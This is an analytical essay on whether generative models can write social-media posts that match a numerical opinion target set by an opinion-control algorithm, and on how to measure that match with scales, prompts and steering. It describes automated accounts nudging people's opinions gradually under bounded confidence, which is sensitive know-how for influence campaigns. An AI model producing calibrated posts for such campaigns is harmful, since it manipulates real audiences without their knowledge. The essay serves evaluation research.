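# Can generative models write persuasive content that matches a numerical opinion target, and how can it be measured?

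## Where the question comes from and what it asks

An opinion controller is an algorithm that observes the opinions in a social network and chooses, as a number, the opinion an automated account should express next. In *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, DeBuse and Warnick (2024) combined such a controller with generative AI. The algorithm picks a value, such as 0.7, and a generative model produces a post or picture expressing that much support. They say this combination makes automated opinion control practical. Whether the content actually expresses the chosen value is a separate question that can be tested by measurement.

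A large language model writes the content. DeBuse and Warnick used OpenAI's GPT-4. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes such a model as a neural network that learns from large text collections to generate text by predicting what comes next. It adds a word or part of a word, then uses the lengthened text to predict the next one. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a short post in favour of compulsory voting and get one. The user can also ask for the post "at a support level of 0.7", but the 0.7 goes into the model as a few more characters of text. An ordinary prompt has no separate control for the level of support, so only a test can show whether asking for 0.7 produces a different post from asking for 0.8.

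### What the number means to a controller

The number comes from opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how opinions spread among people who influence one another. Many models in the field give each person a value between 0 and 1 on some issue. DeBuse and Warnick call this value a "degree of support", a usage much older than their paper. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) describes a value *x* in Morris DeGroot's 1974 averaging model as the degree of support for the extreme labelled 1, and 1 − *x* as support for the extreme labelled 0. Someone at 0.7 on compulsory voting leans towards it but gives the other side some weight.

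DeGroot's model then moves everyone at once, each person to a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours':

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{w_{ii}\,x_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)}{w_{ii} + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>(t)* is person *i*'s opinion at step *t*, *w<sub>ii</sub>* is the weight they give their own view, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight they give neighbour *j*. Suppose a woman's opinion is 0.4, she gives it a weight of 2, and she follows two accounts, at 0.7 and 0.9, with a weight of 1 each. Her next opinion is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.6. If the account at 0.9 is automated and its controller sets it to 0.5 instead, her next opinion is 0.5. The controller can influence people only by choosing the opinion of each automated account at each step.

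In the equation, the 0.9 reaches her directly, but on a real platform she sees a post, which the equation doesn't represent. Classical opinion models "operate on bare scalars, with no notion of language", according to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026). A scalar is a single number. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes formal models for rarely specifying how to convert an argument in ordinary language into a number, or the number back into an utterance. A working controller needs both conversions because it has to read what people post to know where they stand, and write something to act on them.

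A human writer could do the second job, but slowly. Language models offered a way to automate it, and researchers were using them for something similar by 2022. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes a simulation from that year in which Betz used GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of ChatGPT, to put the agents' opinions into words. More recent simulations often use a lookup table to convert numbers into text. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), where opinions run from −1 to 1, an agent at −1 gets a prompt describing a user who is "completely opposed" to a statement, an agent at 0 gets "neutral", and an agent at 0.5 gets "tends to agree". The table has only five values, each with its own sentence, so a controller targeting 0.6 would have to use one of those five sentences.

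Matching a numerical target matters because, in the theory of opinion control, arguing as hard as possible is often not the best strategy. Chen and Zaman (2025) work with "bounded confidence", the idea that only a narrow range of viewpoints can influence a given person. Under that assumption, an agent has to shift its targets' opinions gradually. For example, if an audience at 0.3 ignores anything more than 0.2 away, a post at 0.45 can move it but a post at 0.7 cannot. The simulated users in DeBuse and Warnick's own network also drop their ties to accounts whose posts differ too much from their views, so an account that overshoots can lose its audience altogether. Gradual strategies need posts that express intermediate opinions, and a model that can write only "for" and "against" cannot produce them, however fluent it is.

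### What DeBuse and Warnick tested

The paper contains one test of each conversion. To test reading, DeBuse and Warnick had 12 volunteers rate the degree of support in 25 posts on religion, science and sports. Six separate runs of GPT-4 rated the same posts. The average differences between the volunteers' ratings and the model's on the three topics were 0.023, 0.177 and 0.11, and sarcasm made rating harder.

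Those figures look respectable on a scale one unit long, but how good they are depends on whether the two authors kept the signs of the differences when they averaged, which they do not state. If GPT-4 rates one post 0.2 too high and another 0.2 too low, the signed average is zero, but the average size of the error is 0.2. A figure of 0.023 could therefore mean that the model agreed with the volunteers on nearly every post, or that it disagreed in both directions and the differences cancelled. Cancelling errors may be tolerable for a controller that targets the mood of a whole network, but not for one that has to decide what to post to one person.

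The sample is also small. If the posts were split evenly, each topic would have only eight or nine, so one bad misreading would noticeably affect the average. Sarcasm causes such misreadings because the literal words support what the writer means to mock. A rater who misses the sarcasm might score a post at 0.9 when it belongs at 0.1, which would add 0.1 to the average size of the error across eight posts. Using six runs of GPT-4 doesn't provide six independent ratings. The runs share the same training, so if one takes a sarcastic post literally, the others are likely to do so too.

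Still, this was a real comparison. People and a model rated the same posts, and the results could have come out badly.

The writing test has no such comparison. DeBuse and Warnick had GPT-4 write posts about taking action on climate change for values from 0.1 to 1.0, and they print the five for 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. They also used image generators to make two memes, which they report GPT-4 "properly identified". No person rated the memes. Neither a person nor a model rated the posts, so the only evidence that a post expresses its target value is that GPT-4 was asked for that value.

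Each of the five posts appears beside its number, so a reader judging them can easily find 0.3 in a text labeled 0.3. The volunteers from the reading test could have provided a better check with almost no extra work by rating the posts in shuffled order with the numbers removed.

As an invented example, suppose they had done so and the ratings had come back as 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The posts would be in perfect order, which would impress a reader, but the posts for 0.7 and 0.3 would each be off by 0.2, as much as the distance between the targets 0.7 and 0.5. A generator like this can argue for the correct side and roughly rank posts by strength, but the nudging strategies above would fail with it because the posts meant to be mild would express strong opinions. The printed posts may have been much better or worse than this, but we can't tell without scores.

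Another limitation is that there is only one post per value. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request produces a different text each time. If ten posts written for 0.7 would range from 0.5 to 0.9, a single post cannot show that, and the published one may be closer to its target than most. The posts also cover only one topic, climate change. A model may already be biased on that subject, which could help it match targets at one end of the scale and hinder it at the other. Akbar and colleagues later used an invented policy question to avoid strong existing biases, though such a question is less like the real disputes that campaigns address. Testing several topics, some contested and some not, would at least have shown whether the climate posts were typical.

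The value is supposed to measure support for action on climate change. The most instructive flaw is that the posts for 1.0 and 0.5 shift to whether climate change is real, which is a separate question. Someone may be certain that the climate is warming and oppose a carbon tax, or doubt the science and still favour cleaner energy for the sake of the air or energy independence. If the post for 0.5 expresses doubt about the facts, it could sit at 0.5 on whether climate change is real and somewhere else on whether to act. Two careful raters could then give it quite different scores and both be right, because they are scoring different statements. Adding more raters would not fix this. For the number to have a fixed meaning, someone has to declare the one statement it refers to, and the text has to keep to that statement.

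These are minor criticisms, because the paper was mainly about simulating influencers in a changing network. Its two tests were meant to show that the numbers in the simulation could, in principle, connect to language. The tests also date from early 2024, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so they are poor evidence of what current models can or cannot do. Later researchers did score the output. Yang and colleagues had a second model rate 630 generated responses without seeing the targets, and Akbar and colleagues compared the number each simulated speaker's words were based on with the number a second model estimated from those words.

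### Three claims that travel together

In their abstract and conclusion, DeBuse and Warnick move from generating content at a chosen value, to influencing the people who see it, to shaping a population's opinions, as if achieving one meant achieving them all. This is common, and it makes results in this area sound larger than they are. There are at least three separate claims: that the output matches the number, that it persuades a reader, and that many such outputs shift a population's opinions.

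If a model is asked for a post with an opinion of 0.7, the post matches the target when readers who do not know the target place it near 0.7. Testing this requires a set of targets, the posts generated for them, and scores for those posts. The test does not depend on whether the posts change readers' minds or hold their interest.

Measuring persuasion requires an experiment on readers. One group reads the post, a control group does not, and the difference between the two groups' opinions afterwards is the persuasive effect. A post that every rater places at exactly 1.0 may not change its audience's opinions, and under bounded confidence it probably won't unless the audience already agreed. Chen and Zaman, who design controllers, acknowledge that influence campaigns may have minimal impact if their audiences are not persuaded. A model that is asked for 0.6 and writes something closer to 0.9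 has missed the target, but the post may still be very persuasive.

A good score on matching shows that a post expresses the target value, but it is not evidence that readers then average that value into their own opinion. The two claims are easy to confuse because both use the same scale and because DeGroot's equation links them. In the equation, a follower who meets a neighbour at 0.9 moves towards 0.9 by an amount that the weights fix in advance. This is an assumption about people that makes the mathematics easier.

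The population claim depends on further conditions. People have to see the posts, which depends on followers and on how platforms rank content. They also see other posts, including some with opposing arguments. Any effect has to last, even after people talk with friends who never saw the posts. An experiment in which volunteers read one text and answer a question measures hardly any of this. Simulations can include all of it, but only as assumptions. If the update rule moves every agent towards the opinions it hears, the simulated population will shift because of that rule, whether or not real people would.

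*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports results on both matching a stance and shifting opinion. In the matching test, each agent was given a profile and an initial stance, and the agents adopted their stances with a macro-F1 of 0.68, against 0.39 for a baseline. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score averaged over categories, with 1 as perfect, so it measures whether an agent took the right side but not how strongly. In the opinion test, 80 AI agents joined a simulated population and opposed its majority. The share in favour of capitalism ended at 58.8%, compared with 89.4% without the agents, and the share in favour of feminism ended at 75.5%, compared with 79.5%.

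With the same number of agents, the fall was thus 30.6 percentage points on one topic and 4 on another. Neither figure could have been worked out from the 0.68. Because the population was simulated, even the larger fall mainly shows how the simulated members respond to one another. Only a study of people could show whether they would respond in the same way.

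## Deciding what the number stands for

A matching test compares a target, such as 0.7, with readers' rating of the stance in the finished post, so both numbers have to measure the same thing. Before "0.7 in favour" can be measured, an evaluator has to specify the proposition, define 0 and 1, and decide what belongs in the middle.

In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the psychologist Thurstone compared measuring an attitude to measuring a table. No single number describes a table, but people can measure one because the context makes clear whether they want its height or its cost. Measuring an attitude also requires choosing one aspect of it. For the American debate over banning alcohol, Thurstone chose to measure how far people thought the law should restrict drinking. The claim that prohibition had increased tobacco use is an opinion about prohibition, but it cannot be placed on that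 scale because it does not show how much restriction the speaker wants. The 2024 climate posts that drifted from whether to act to whether warming is real had the same fault.

The ends of the scale also need careful definition. For the proposition "voting should be compulsory", a text at 0.5 takes neither side if 0 means full opposition, but expresses moderate support if 0 means no support, in which case a neutral text belongs at 0. A prompt asking for "a support level of 0.5" allows either reading. If 0 means full opposition, it must also mean opposition to the proposition itself, not to a related one. A full opponent of compulsory voting wants voting to be voluntary but may still vote at every election, so a post urging people to stay at home does not belong at 0.

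### What 0.7 could measure

Even with the proposition and poles in place, several different quantities fit on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | What 0.7 would mean | Sample text |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of support | The text is fairly supportive | "I'd back compulsory voting, though I have some doubts about it." |
| Share of arguments | About 70% of the arguments are in favour | "It would raise turnout and make parties court poorer voters, but it punishes people who abstain on principle." |
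| Writer's confidence | The writer is about 70% sure | "Voting should probably be compulsory, but I could be wrong." |
| Vehemence | The language is fairly heated, on the supporting side | "It's a disgrace that we still let people skip elections." |
| Reach of the policy | The measure is well on the way to the harshest one available | "Anyone who misses an election should pay a $500 fine." |

Support, reach, vehemence and confidence can easily differ within one text. "Having weighed the evidence, I recommend prison for citizens who fail to vote" backs an extreme policy in calm language. It scores near 1 for support and for reach, but only about 0.5 for vehemence if the ends of that scale are furious opposition and furious support. "For heaven's sake, can the government PLEASE just send people a reminder!" is heated, but it asks for very little and takes no position on compulsory voting. A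 writer can also be certain that compulsory voting would be a slight improvement, which combines high confidence with mild support.

Suppose a model is given a target of 0.7 and writes the same post it would write for 1.0, but with milder language and the same demands. Two raters can correctly disagree about whether it hit the target if they measure different things. A rater who scores how forceful the language is will report that it did, while one who scores how far the demands go will report no change from the 1.0 post.

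Yang and colleagues avoid one version of this confusion by defining each argument's side by whether it supports or opposes the proposition, regardless of sentiment. For example, an angry complaint about low turnout is negative in tone but can still support compulsory voting. They also list what their number leaves out, including partial agreement on sub-issues and trade-offs between values, so two of their agents can have the same score for different reasons.

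Degree of support is the natural choice for testing an opinion controller, because it is the quantity the controller's equations average. But it is hard to measure, because a rater cannot simply count it.

### Counting the content on each side

Raters can count arguments, at least roughly. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a five-level scale for classifying the essays, blogs and similar texts that language models write on political issues at users' request. At level 1, the text "exclusively" (100%) highlights the favourable side. At level 2, it does so "overwhelmingly" (about 90%), with a small mention of the other side or some qualification. Level 3 is neutral or ambivalent, levels 4 and 5 mirror levels 2 and 1, and refusals have a separate label. Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses this way and disagreed on only 14.

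The agreement is very good, and the wording probably explains part of it, since a rater can rule out level 1 by finding a single opposing point. But the rule gives odd results as a measure of support. "Compulsory voting is fine, I suppose" is rated level 1 because it mentions nothing against compulsory voting. A passionate campaigner's text is rated level 2 if it raises an objection, even if only to refute it.

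A bigger problem is that the scale has no obvious level for an opinion target of 0.7. A text with 70% of its content in favour falls well short of 90%, but the instructions also exclude it from level 3 because it has a clear tendency. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) lowered the threshold for levels 2 and 4 to 75% so that raters would not record distinctly one-sided texts as neutral. The gap in the scale matters less for detecting bias in models, which was Röttger and colleagues' aim.

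Researchers must also choose how to convert the levels into numbers. Even spacing gives 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so level 2 is 0.75. Converting by share of content makes level 2 0.9 instead. If raters put a post written for a target of 0.75 at level 2, its error is zero under the first conversion and 0.15 under the second.

### Thurstone's eleven piles

Thurstone's solution was to let readers determine the distances. His method of equal-appearing intervals works like this:

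1. The researcher fixes the variable, collects opinions on it, and edits them down to about a hundred short statements, each on its own card.
2. Two or three hundred people sort the cards into eleven piles, from most strongly in favour to most strongly against. Only the end piles and the middle one have labels, and the sorters try to make the steps between piles look even. They judge what each statement expresses, whether or not they agree with it.
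3. Each statement's scale value is the median of its placements, the point with half of them on either side.
4. The spread of the placements measures ambiguity. The researcher drops statements that different people put in very different piles.
5. People then mark the statements they agree with. If those who endorse a statement also endorse others from all over the scale, it reveals little about where they stand, and the researcher drops it as irrelevant.
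6. About twenty evenly spaced statements make up the final scale.

In *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), Thurstone and Chave applied the method to opinions about the church, with low values for favourable statements. A statement about worshipping God better outdoors than in church had a scale value of 6.9, and the middle half of its placements spanned 1.7 piles. Another statement, that the church is good for the uneducated but useless to the educated, had almost the same value, 6.7, but the middle half of its placements spanned 3.6 piles. Readers disagreed about what this second statement expressed, even though its median placement was mildly critical.

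A generated post has a median rating of 0.7 if ten readers all rate it 0.7, but also if five rate it 0.5 and five rate it 0.9. If the target is 0.7, the readers agree that the post hit it only in the first case, so an evaluator should report the spread along with the median.

The method carries over to posts with little change. Thurstone's piles cover a line from 0 to 11, so with support at the high end, a median of 7.7 corresponds to 0.7, and the neutral pile runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. The panel need not be enormous, since the scale values moved by an average of only 0.074 of a pile when Thurstone and Chave went from 150 sorters to 300. But Thurstone had to assume that sorters' own opinions would not affect where they put the cards.

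Social media posts, however, are harder to sort than statements on cards. Wang, in *Suggested Criteria for Writing Attitude Statements* (1932), advised limiting a statement to about fifteen words and one complete thought, because extra ideas confuse sorters. Most posts break both rules, so evaluators should expect sorters to disagree more about where to place them.

### Which claims the scores support

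Whether the piles really are evenly spaced affects what an evaluator can do with the scores. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes ordinal scales, such as mineral hardness, which preserve only order, from interval scales, such as temperature in Celsius, whose steps are also equal.

If stance scores are ordinal, an evaluator can report medians and claim that the post for 0.7 reads as more supportive than the post for 0.5. The evaluator needs an interval scale to claim that a post missed its target by 0.2, or that the step from 0.5 to 0.7 is as large as the step from 0.7 to 0.9. DeGroot's equation also requires an interval scale, because it averages opinions. Even on an interval scale, 0.8 is not "twice as supportive" as 0.4, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

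The spacing between labels can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose the target is 0.75, and model A writes two posts that are mostly in favour, while model B writes one neutral post and one entirely in favour. With even spacing, both models average 0.75. If "mostly" counts as 0.9 instead, model A averages 0.9 and model B still averages 0.75, so model B looks better even though neither of its posts is near the target.

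Sometimes the choice hardly matters. To compare their system with human discussions, Yang and colleagues converted six-point survey answers into stances of about 0.05, 0.18, 0.38, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even spacing would have given 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The two sets of values differ by at most about 0.05, which matters only if the errors being measured are equally small.

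Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply Stevens's distinction. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and he advised caution instead of a ban. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his categories as a guide to choosing statistics. Thurstone and Chave admitted in *The Measurement of Attitude* that they were "not at all sure" their method was theoretically correct. A reasonable compromise is to report first whether the posts fall in the right order, then compute the average error under two plausible spacings. If changing the spacing changes which of two models has the lower error, the data do not support ranking them.

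### What belongs at 0.5

At least four kinds of post can end up at the midpoint. A balanced post gives equal weight to the cases for and against compulsory voting. An ambivalent post expresses the writer's strong feelings both ways: "I love the idea of everyone voting and I hate the idea of fining people who don't." An indifferent post comes from a writer who doesn't care either way. An irrelevant post, such as "polling stations open at seven," doesn't address whether voting should be compulsory.

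Existing scales divide these up differently. The "neutral" label in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) covers texts that have no discernible stance, are unrelated, are purely informational or are too ambiguous to classify. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) had raters use 0 for passages that were "genuinely neutral, descriptive, mixed or reasonably balanced", with a separate option for unrelated or unclear ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) goes further and separately records whether a text discusses the issue and what stance it takes.

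The separate record is useful because it keeps posts that express no opinion from being counted as successes. If a model is asked for ten posts at 0.5 and writes ten about opening hours, raters who have to give each one a number will choose 0.5, and the measured error will be zero. Refusals can be miscounted in the same way.

A midpoint score can mislead even when the text is relevant. When 100 people in Wang's study sorted the statement that college athletics are "a necessary evil", 31 put it just on one side of the neutral pile and 34 just on the other. Only four chose the neutral pile, although the median falls right at its edge. A midpoint score can also mislead when sorters agree on it. Thurstone and Chave's sorters consistently placed "I don't believe church-going will do anyone any harm" near the middle, at 5.3, but the two researchers discarded the statement because people with very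 different attitudes to the church endorsed it.

Averaging across posts creates a similar problem. On a scale from −2 to +2, Chalkidis reports a mean of 0.00 for one model's answers to a set of neutral questions about immigration. Fifty balanced answers would give that mean, and so would 25 at −2 and 25 at +2. Counting the answers at each level would distinguish the two cases.

Psychologists ask for two ratings to separate ambivalence from indifference. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, had 100 students rate from 1 to 6 how positive their evaluation of a fictitious person was, ignoring anything negative, and then how negative it was, ignoring anything positive. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.82 with an ordinary single scale of liking. But a single scale doesn't show how strong both feelings are. Ratings of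 5 and 5 have the same difference as ratings of 1 and 1, although the first pair indicates ambivalence and the second indifference. The simplest index of ambivalence is the lower of the two ratings, which is 5 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Raters could likewise give a post separate scores for how strongly it supports and opposes a proposition, though Riketta studied people's feelings, not texts.

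Some evaluations define "neutral" differently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) assesses neutrality by looking at the request and the answer together, and it counts faithfully carrying out a one-sided request as neutral. By that standard, a post at 1 is neutral if the user asked for a post at 1. This definition makes sense for judging an assistant, but it can't show whether a post sits at 0.5.

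### A five-level scale for one proposition

For example, if the proposition is "The law should require every eligible citizen to vote in national elections", the number might stand for the degree of support the text expresses.

| Value | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Endorses the requirement and leaves no reservation standing. Any objections appear only for the text to answer them. |
| 0.75 | Comes down in favour but leaves at least one reservation or doubt unanswered. |
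| 0.5 | Discusses the requirement without coming down on either side. The rater also notes whether the text is balanced, ambivalent or indifferent. |
| 0.25 | Comes down against but leaves at least one point in favour unanswered. |
| 0 | Rejects the requirement and concedes nothing. Any arguments in favour appear only for the text to answer them. |
| No number | Does not address whether the law should require voting, refuses the task, or is too unclear to place. |

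Raters ignore tone and the size of any penalty, so the calm call for prison sentences scores 1. The heated plea for reminders gets no number. The campaigner who refutes an objection scores 1 here, though IssueBench would put the same text at level 2. Confidence is harder to exclude. These anchors treat stated doubt as a reservation, and an evaluator who wants to separate doubt from reservations would need a second rating. Evaluators should write any anchors before seeing the output, to avoid the temptation to fit them to the posts.

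Five levels may be too coarse for testing a target of 0.7, because no single rater can choose that value. Four raters choosing 0.75 and one choosing 0.5 would average 0.7, but that average would reflect disagreement between them. A controller that moves in steps of 0.1 needs a finer scale, and so does a test of Yang and colleagues' system, which gives the model instructions in ten grades of intensity.

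Readers struggle to use even five levels consistently. When Amayuelas and colleagues had two people rate the same 95 English passages, the raters chose the same level for 62.1% of them and came within one level for 89.5%. All the passages came from neutral requests, so many probably sat near the middle, where adjacent levels are hard to tell apart. Automatic scoring has similar trouble. The best classifier that Röttger and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 0.77 on their five levels plus refusals, and 0.88 once they merged "only" with "mostly". In both cases, it was easier to judge which side a passage took than how strongly it took it. A scale with more levels also needs more anchors, and it is hard to describe the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 so that two people would apply it the same way.

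It is therefore safer to start with five levels and use only those as targets, so that a post written for 0.75 can score exactly 0.75. Finer levels are worth adding only if raters can agree on scores using the first five.

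## Asking the model for a position

After choosing a proposition and a scale, an evaluator can ask a model for posts. The evaluator can give the model its target in several ways, and what accurate posts would show depends on the method.

| Condition | What the model gets | What accurate posts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | A request for a post at 0.7, with the scale explained | The model can turn a number into a position |
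| Verbal description | A request for a "fairly supportive" post | The model can follow the phrase, and someone matched the phrase to 0.7 correctly |
| Worked examples | The number, plus sample posts with their scores | The model can fill the gaps between the samples |
| Steering | An ordinary request, while software shifts the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount | The model has an internal direction that tracks the position |
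| Fine-tuning | The number, after extra training on scored posts | A model can learn the scale from data |
| Scoring and revision | The number, then its draft's score and a request to revise | The writer and the scorer together can reach the target |

A controller only needs a post at the right value, so any of these methods would work. But success with one method doesn't show that another works. For example, a fine-tuned model that hits its targets is no evidence that an ordinary chatbot can do so from a number in the prompt.

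The most detailed comparisons of these methods measure style (such as formality) or sentiment (how positive or negative the wording sounds). Both differ from stance, since a cheerful, informal post can still oppose compulsory voting. These studies help explain how control tends to fail, but their error figures don't directly measure errors in stance.

### A number in the prompt

The climate posts in *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread* came from bare numbers, but nobody scored them. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) also prompted models with bare numbers. They gave each model a story or a review and asked it to rewrite one sentence to a stated sentiment between −1 and 1. They then scored the new sentence with VADER, a rule-based program for rating sentiment.

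On the stories, a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) missed its targets by 0.56 on average. The 9-billion-parameter version missed by 0.39, and the largest model tested, with 120 billion parameters, missed by 0.30.

If the targets were spread evenly from −1 to 1, a model that ignored them and always wrote a neutral sentence would have an average error of about 0.5, so the smallest Gemma did about as badly as a model that ignores the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same baseline is 0.25, so an average error of 0.25 would be no better than ignoring the target. Errors also fell steadily as model size increased, so small models are a poor guide to what large ones can do.

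In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared numbers in the prompt with a control inside the generation process. They used 100 real writing requests and 35 style attributes, and tested 30 settings that each controlled one, two or three attributes. For the numeric version, they added an instruction such as "formality: 2/7" to the prompt. A judge model then rated each output from 1 to 7.

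If a model followed the numbers exactly, the rating would rise by one point for each step, a slope of 1. With numeric prompts the slope was 0.31, which is severe compression, since going from level 1 to level 7 raised the rating by less than two points. The slope fell from 0.45 when the prompt set one attribute to 0.26 when it set three, which is a reason to be careful about testing stance with a prompt that also sets a tone and a personality.

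The internal control works on the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. At each step, the software computes the probability of every word *x* twice, once with the style phrase in the prompt (*p<sub>a</sub>*) and once without it (*p*<sub>0</sub>), and then exaggerates or reduces the difference:

$$\log p_\lambda(x) = \log p_0(x) + \lambda\,[\log p_a(x) - \log p_0(x)]$$

Suppose "delighted" has a probability of 1% normally and 4% when the prompt includes an instruction to be enthusiastic. Setting λ to 0 leaves the probability at 1%, and setting it to 1 gives 4%, the same as ordinary prompting. Setting λ to 2 applies the fourfold increase twice, giving 16% before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

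This control had a slope of 0.58, nearly double that of the numeric prompts, and it was steeper for 30 of the 35 attributes. Among the exceptions, the slope for "friendly" fell from 0.34 to 0.10, and the slope for "generous" became slightly negative, so turning the control up made the text a little less generous.

An average slope also doesn't show where along the scale the ratings change. Zhang and colleagues spaced λ evenly from −10 to 10 across the seven levels, which puts level 5 at about 3.3, the point where they found that the effect stopped growing. Levels 5, 6 and 7 must therefore have read much alike, and nearly all the change above the midpoint must have come between levels 4 and 5. A test of stance should include a plot of the ratings at every level, which would show this.

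### Numbers turned into words

Many systems never give the model the numerical target. Yang and colleagues set 21 target positions in their test, but their software first converts each position into one of ten verbal instructions, so at least one instruction must cover at least three targets. The model gets the same request for each of those targets, and any difference between the resulting posts is due to chance. A test with ten instructions can show at most ten levels of control, however many targets it sets.

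A high correlation between targets and posts doesn't show that a model can produce many distinct levels of opinion. Suppose software sorts targets between 0 and 1 into ten equal bins, and the model always writes a post exactly at the middle of the bin. The targets 0.61 and 0.69 then produce identical requests, yet the correlation between evenly spread targets and the posts' positions would be 0.995. Even with four bins it would be 0.97. To find out how many distinct levels a model can produce, an evaluator should check whether raters can tell the posts for neighbouring levels apart.

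How closely a model matches a requested level depends heavily on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked models for text at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. For each model and attribute, they tried 20 candidate phrases on a separate set of questions and kept the ten that tracked the scale best. On the study's own measure, GPT-4's calibration error for happiness was 0.45 with the phrases chosen for it, 1.25 with phrases chosen for other models, and 1.76 with a general list running from "extremely" through "somewhat" to "not extremely". At one level of formality, the best phrase for GPT-4 was "Highly Inappropriate", while the best for Llama 2 was a word for neutral.

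The models are old, but the lesson probably still applies. A phrase list is part of the system under test, so the evaluator should publish it and recheck it for each new model.

Zhou and colleagues also found that prompting worked about as well as editing the models' internal representations, or slightly better. This seems to conflict with the 2026 comparison, where internal control had the advantage. The two studies used different internal methods and different prompts. The 2024 prompts contained phrases chosen by trial, while the 2026 prompts contained raw numbers. Prompting may have done worse in 2026 more because of the raw numbers than because of a weakness in prompting itself.

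Prompts that describe the target in words can also compress the range of scores. Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for stories with positive, neutral and negative endings, with and without "very" in the prompt. Adding "very" made little difference. The VADER sentiment scores rarely came near either extreme, and they leaned positive even when the prompt asked for a negative ending. In a stance test, the same compression and bias would keep a controller from reaching one end of the scale. VADER may partly explain these results, since it is poor at detecting implied sentiment and could give a quietly tragic ending a mild score.

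Some prompts state the position in both words and numbers. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) describes the strength of the opinion in words, then gives the equivalent percentage, from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). If the posts come out in the right order, it is unclear whether the words or the percentage were responsible. Testing the words alone, the percentage alone and both together would separate their effects. The prompt also tells the model not to mention numbers, which is sensible in any such test because a post containing "I'm 70% in favour" would give the scorer the answer.

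A verbal scale can also vary tone along with degree of support. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) uses political personas of graded intensity, with hedged language in the moderate descriptions and uncompromising language in the radical ones. That suits an audit of how far a model will follow a persona. But if the goal is to vary degree of support, the descriptions should all be equally calm, or the model may change only its tone.

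### Worked examples

Sample posts can teach a model what the numbers mean, but only if each post expresses an opinion as strong as its number implies. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, where 0 is neutral, a post labelled +0.9 says that remote work "gives people more flexibility and improves work-life balance". Many readers would call that mild, so a model that correctly followed this example would write mild posts when asked for +0.9.

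Raters should therefore score the samples. Some targets should also fall between the samples' scores, because a model can match a sample's score by paraphrasing it. With the five-level scale for compulsory voting, the prompt could include posts at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the test could concentrate on 0.25 and 0.75. Samples about a different proposition make copying even harder.

### Steering with an adjustable coefficient

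Steering looks like the natural match for a controller because its setting is already a number. The usual method starts with two sets of text, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. The software records the model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text, and subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first. The difference is a steering vector, *v*. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

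$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering vector. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) derives political vectors from left-leaning and right-leaning prompts. A left–right vector could shift a model's position on many issues at once, though, so a test on compulsory voting would need a vector derived from texts for and against it.

α works as a dial only if raising it always strengthens the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among several properties that a direction inside a model may or may not have. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested it on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The trait generally grew stronger up to a low or moderate coefficient and then weakened. Coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range, approaching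 zero at the highest coefficients.

The same stance score can come from two different steering coefficients. For example, a post might score 0.6 at a coefficient of 2, 0.8 at 4, and 0.6 again at 8 because the text becomes incoherent. The two 0.6 posts can't be told apart by stance score alone, so coherence needs to be scored as well. Steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones.

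How well steering worked depended on the behaviour. It scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly higher than prompting the same model (87.9). On recognizable types of people, such as vegan advocates, it scored 67.1, while prompting scored 88.7. This category is perhaps the closest in the study to a stance.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) limited the loss of coherence by choosing, for each of 36 style traits, the layer and coefficient that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. Some traits still barely appeared. Conditional expressions were among the ten least steerable traits in both models tested, which could matter for stance because people often express partial support conditionally, as in "I'd support it if the fines were small." Many vectors also had weaker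 effects when the task changed from short questions to summaries and emails. A coefficient tuned on one kind of post, or one proposition, therefore needs testing on others.

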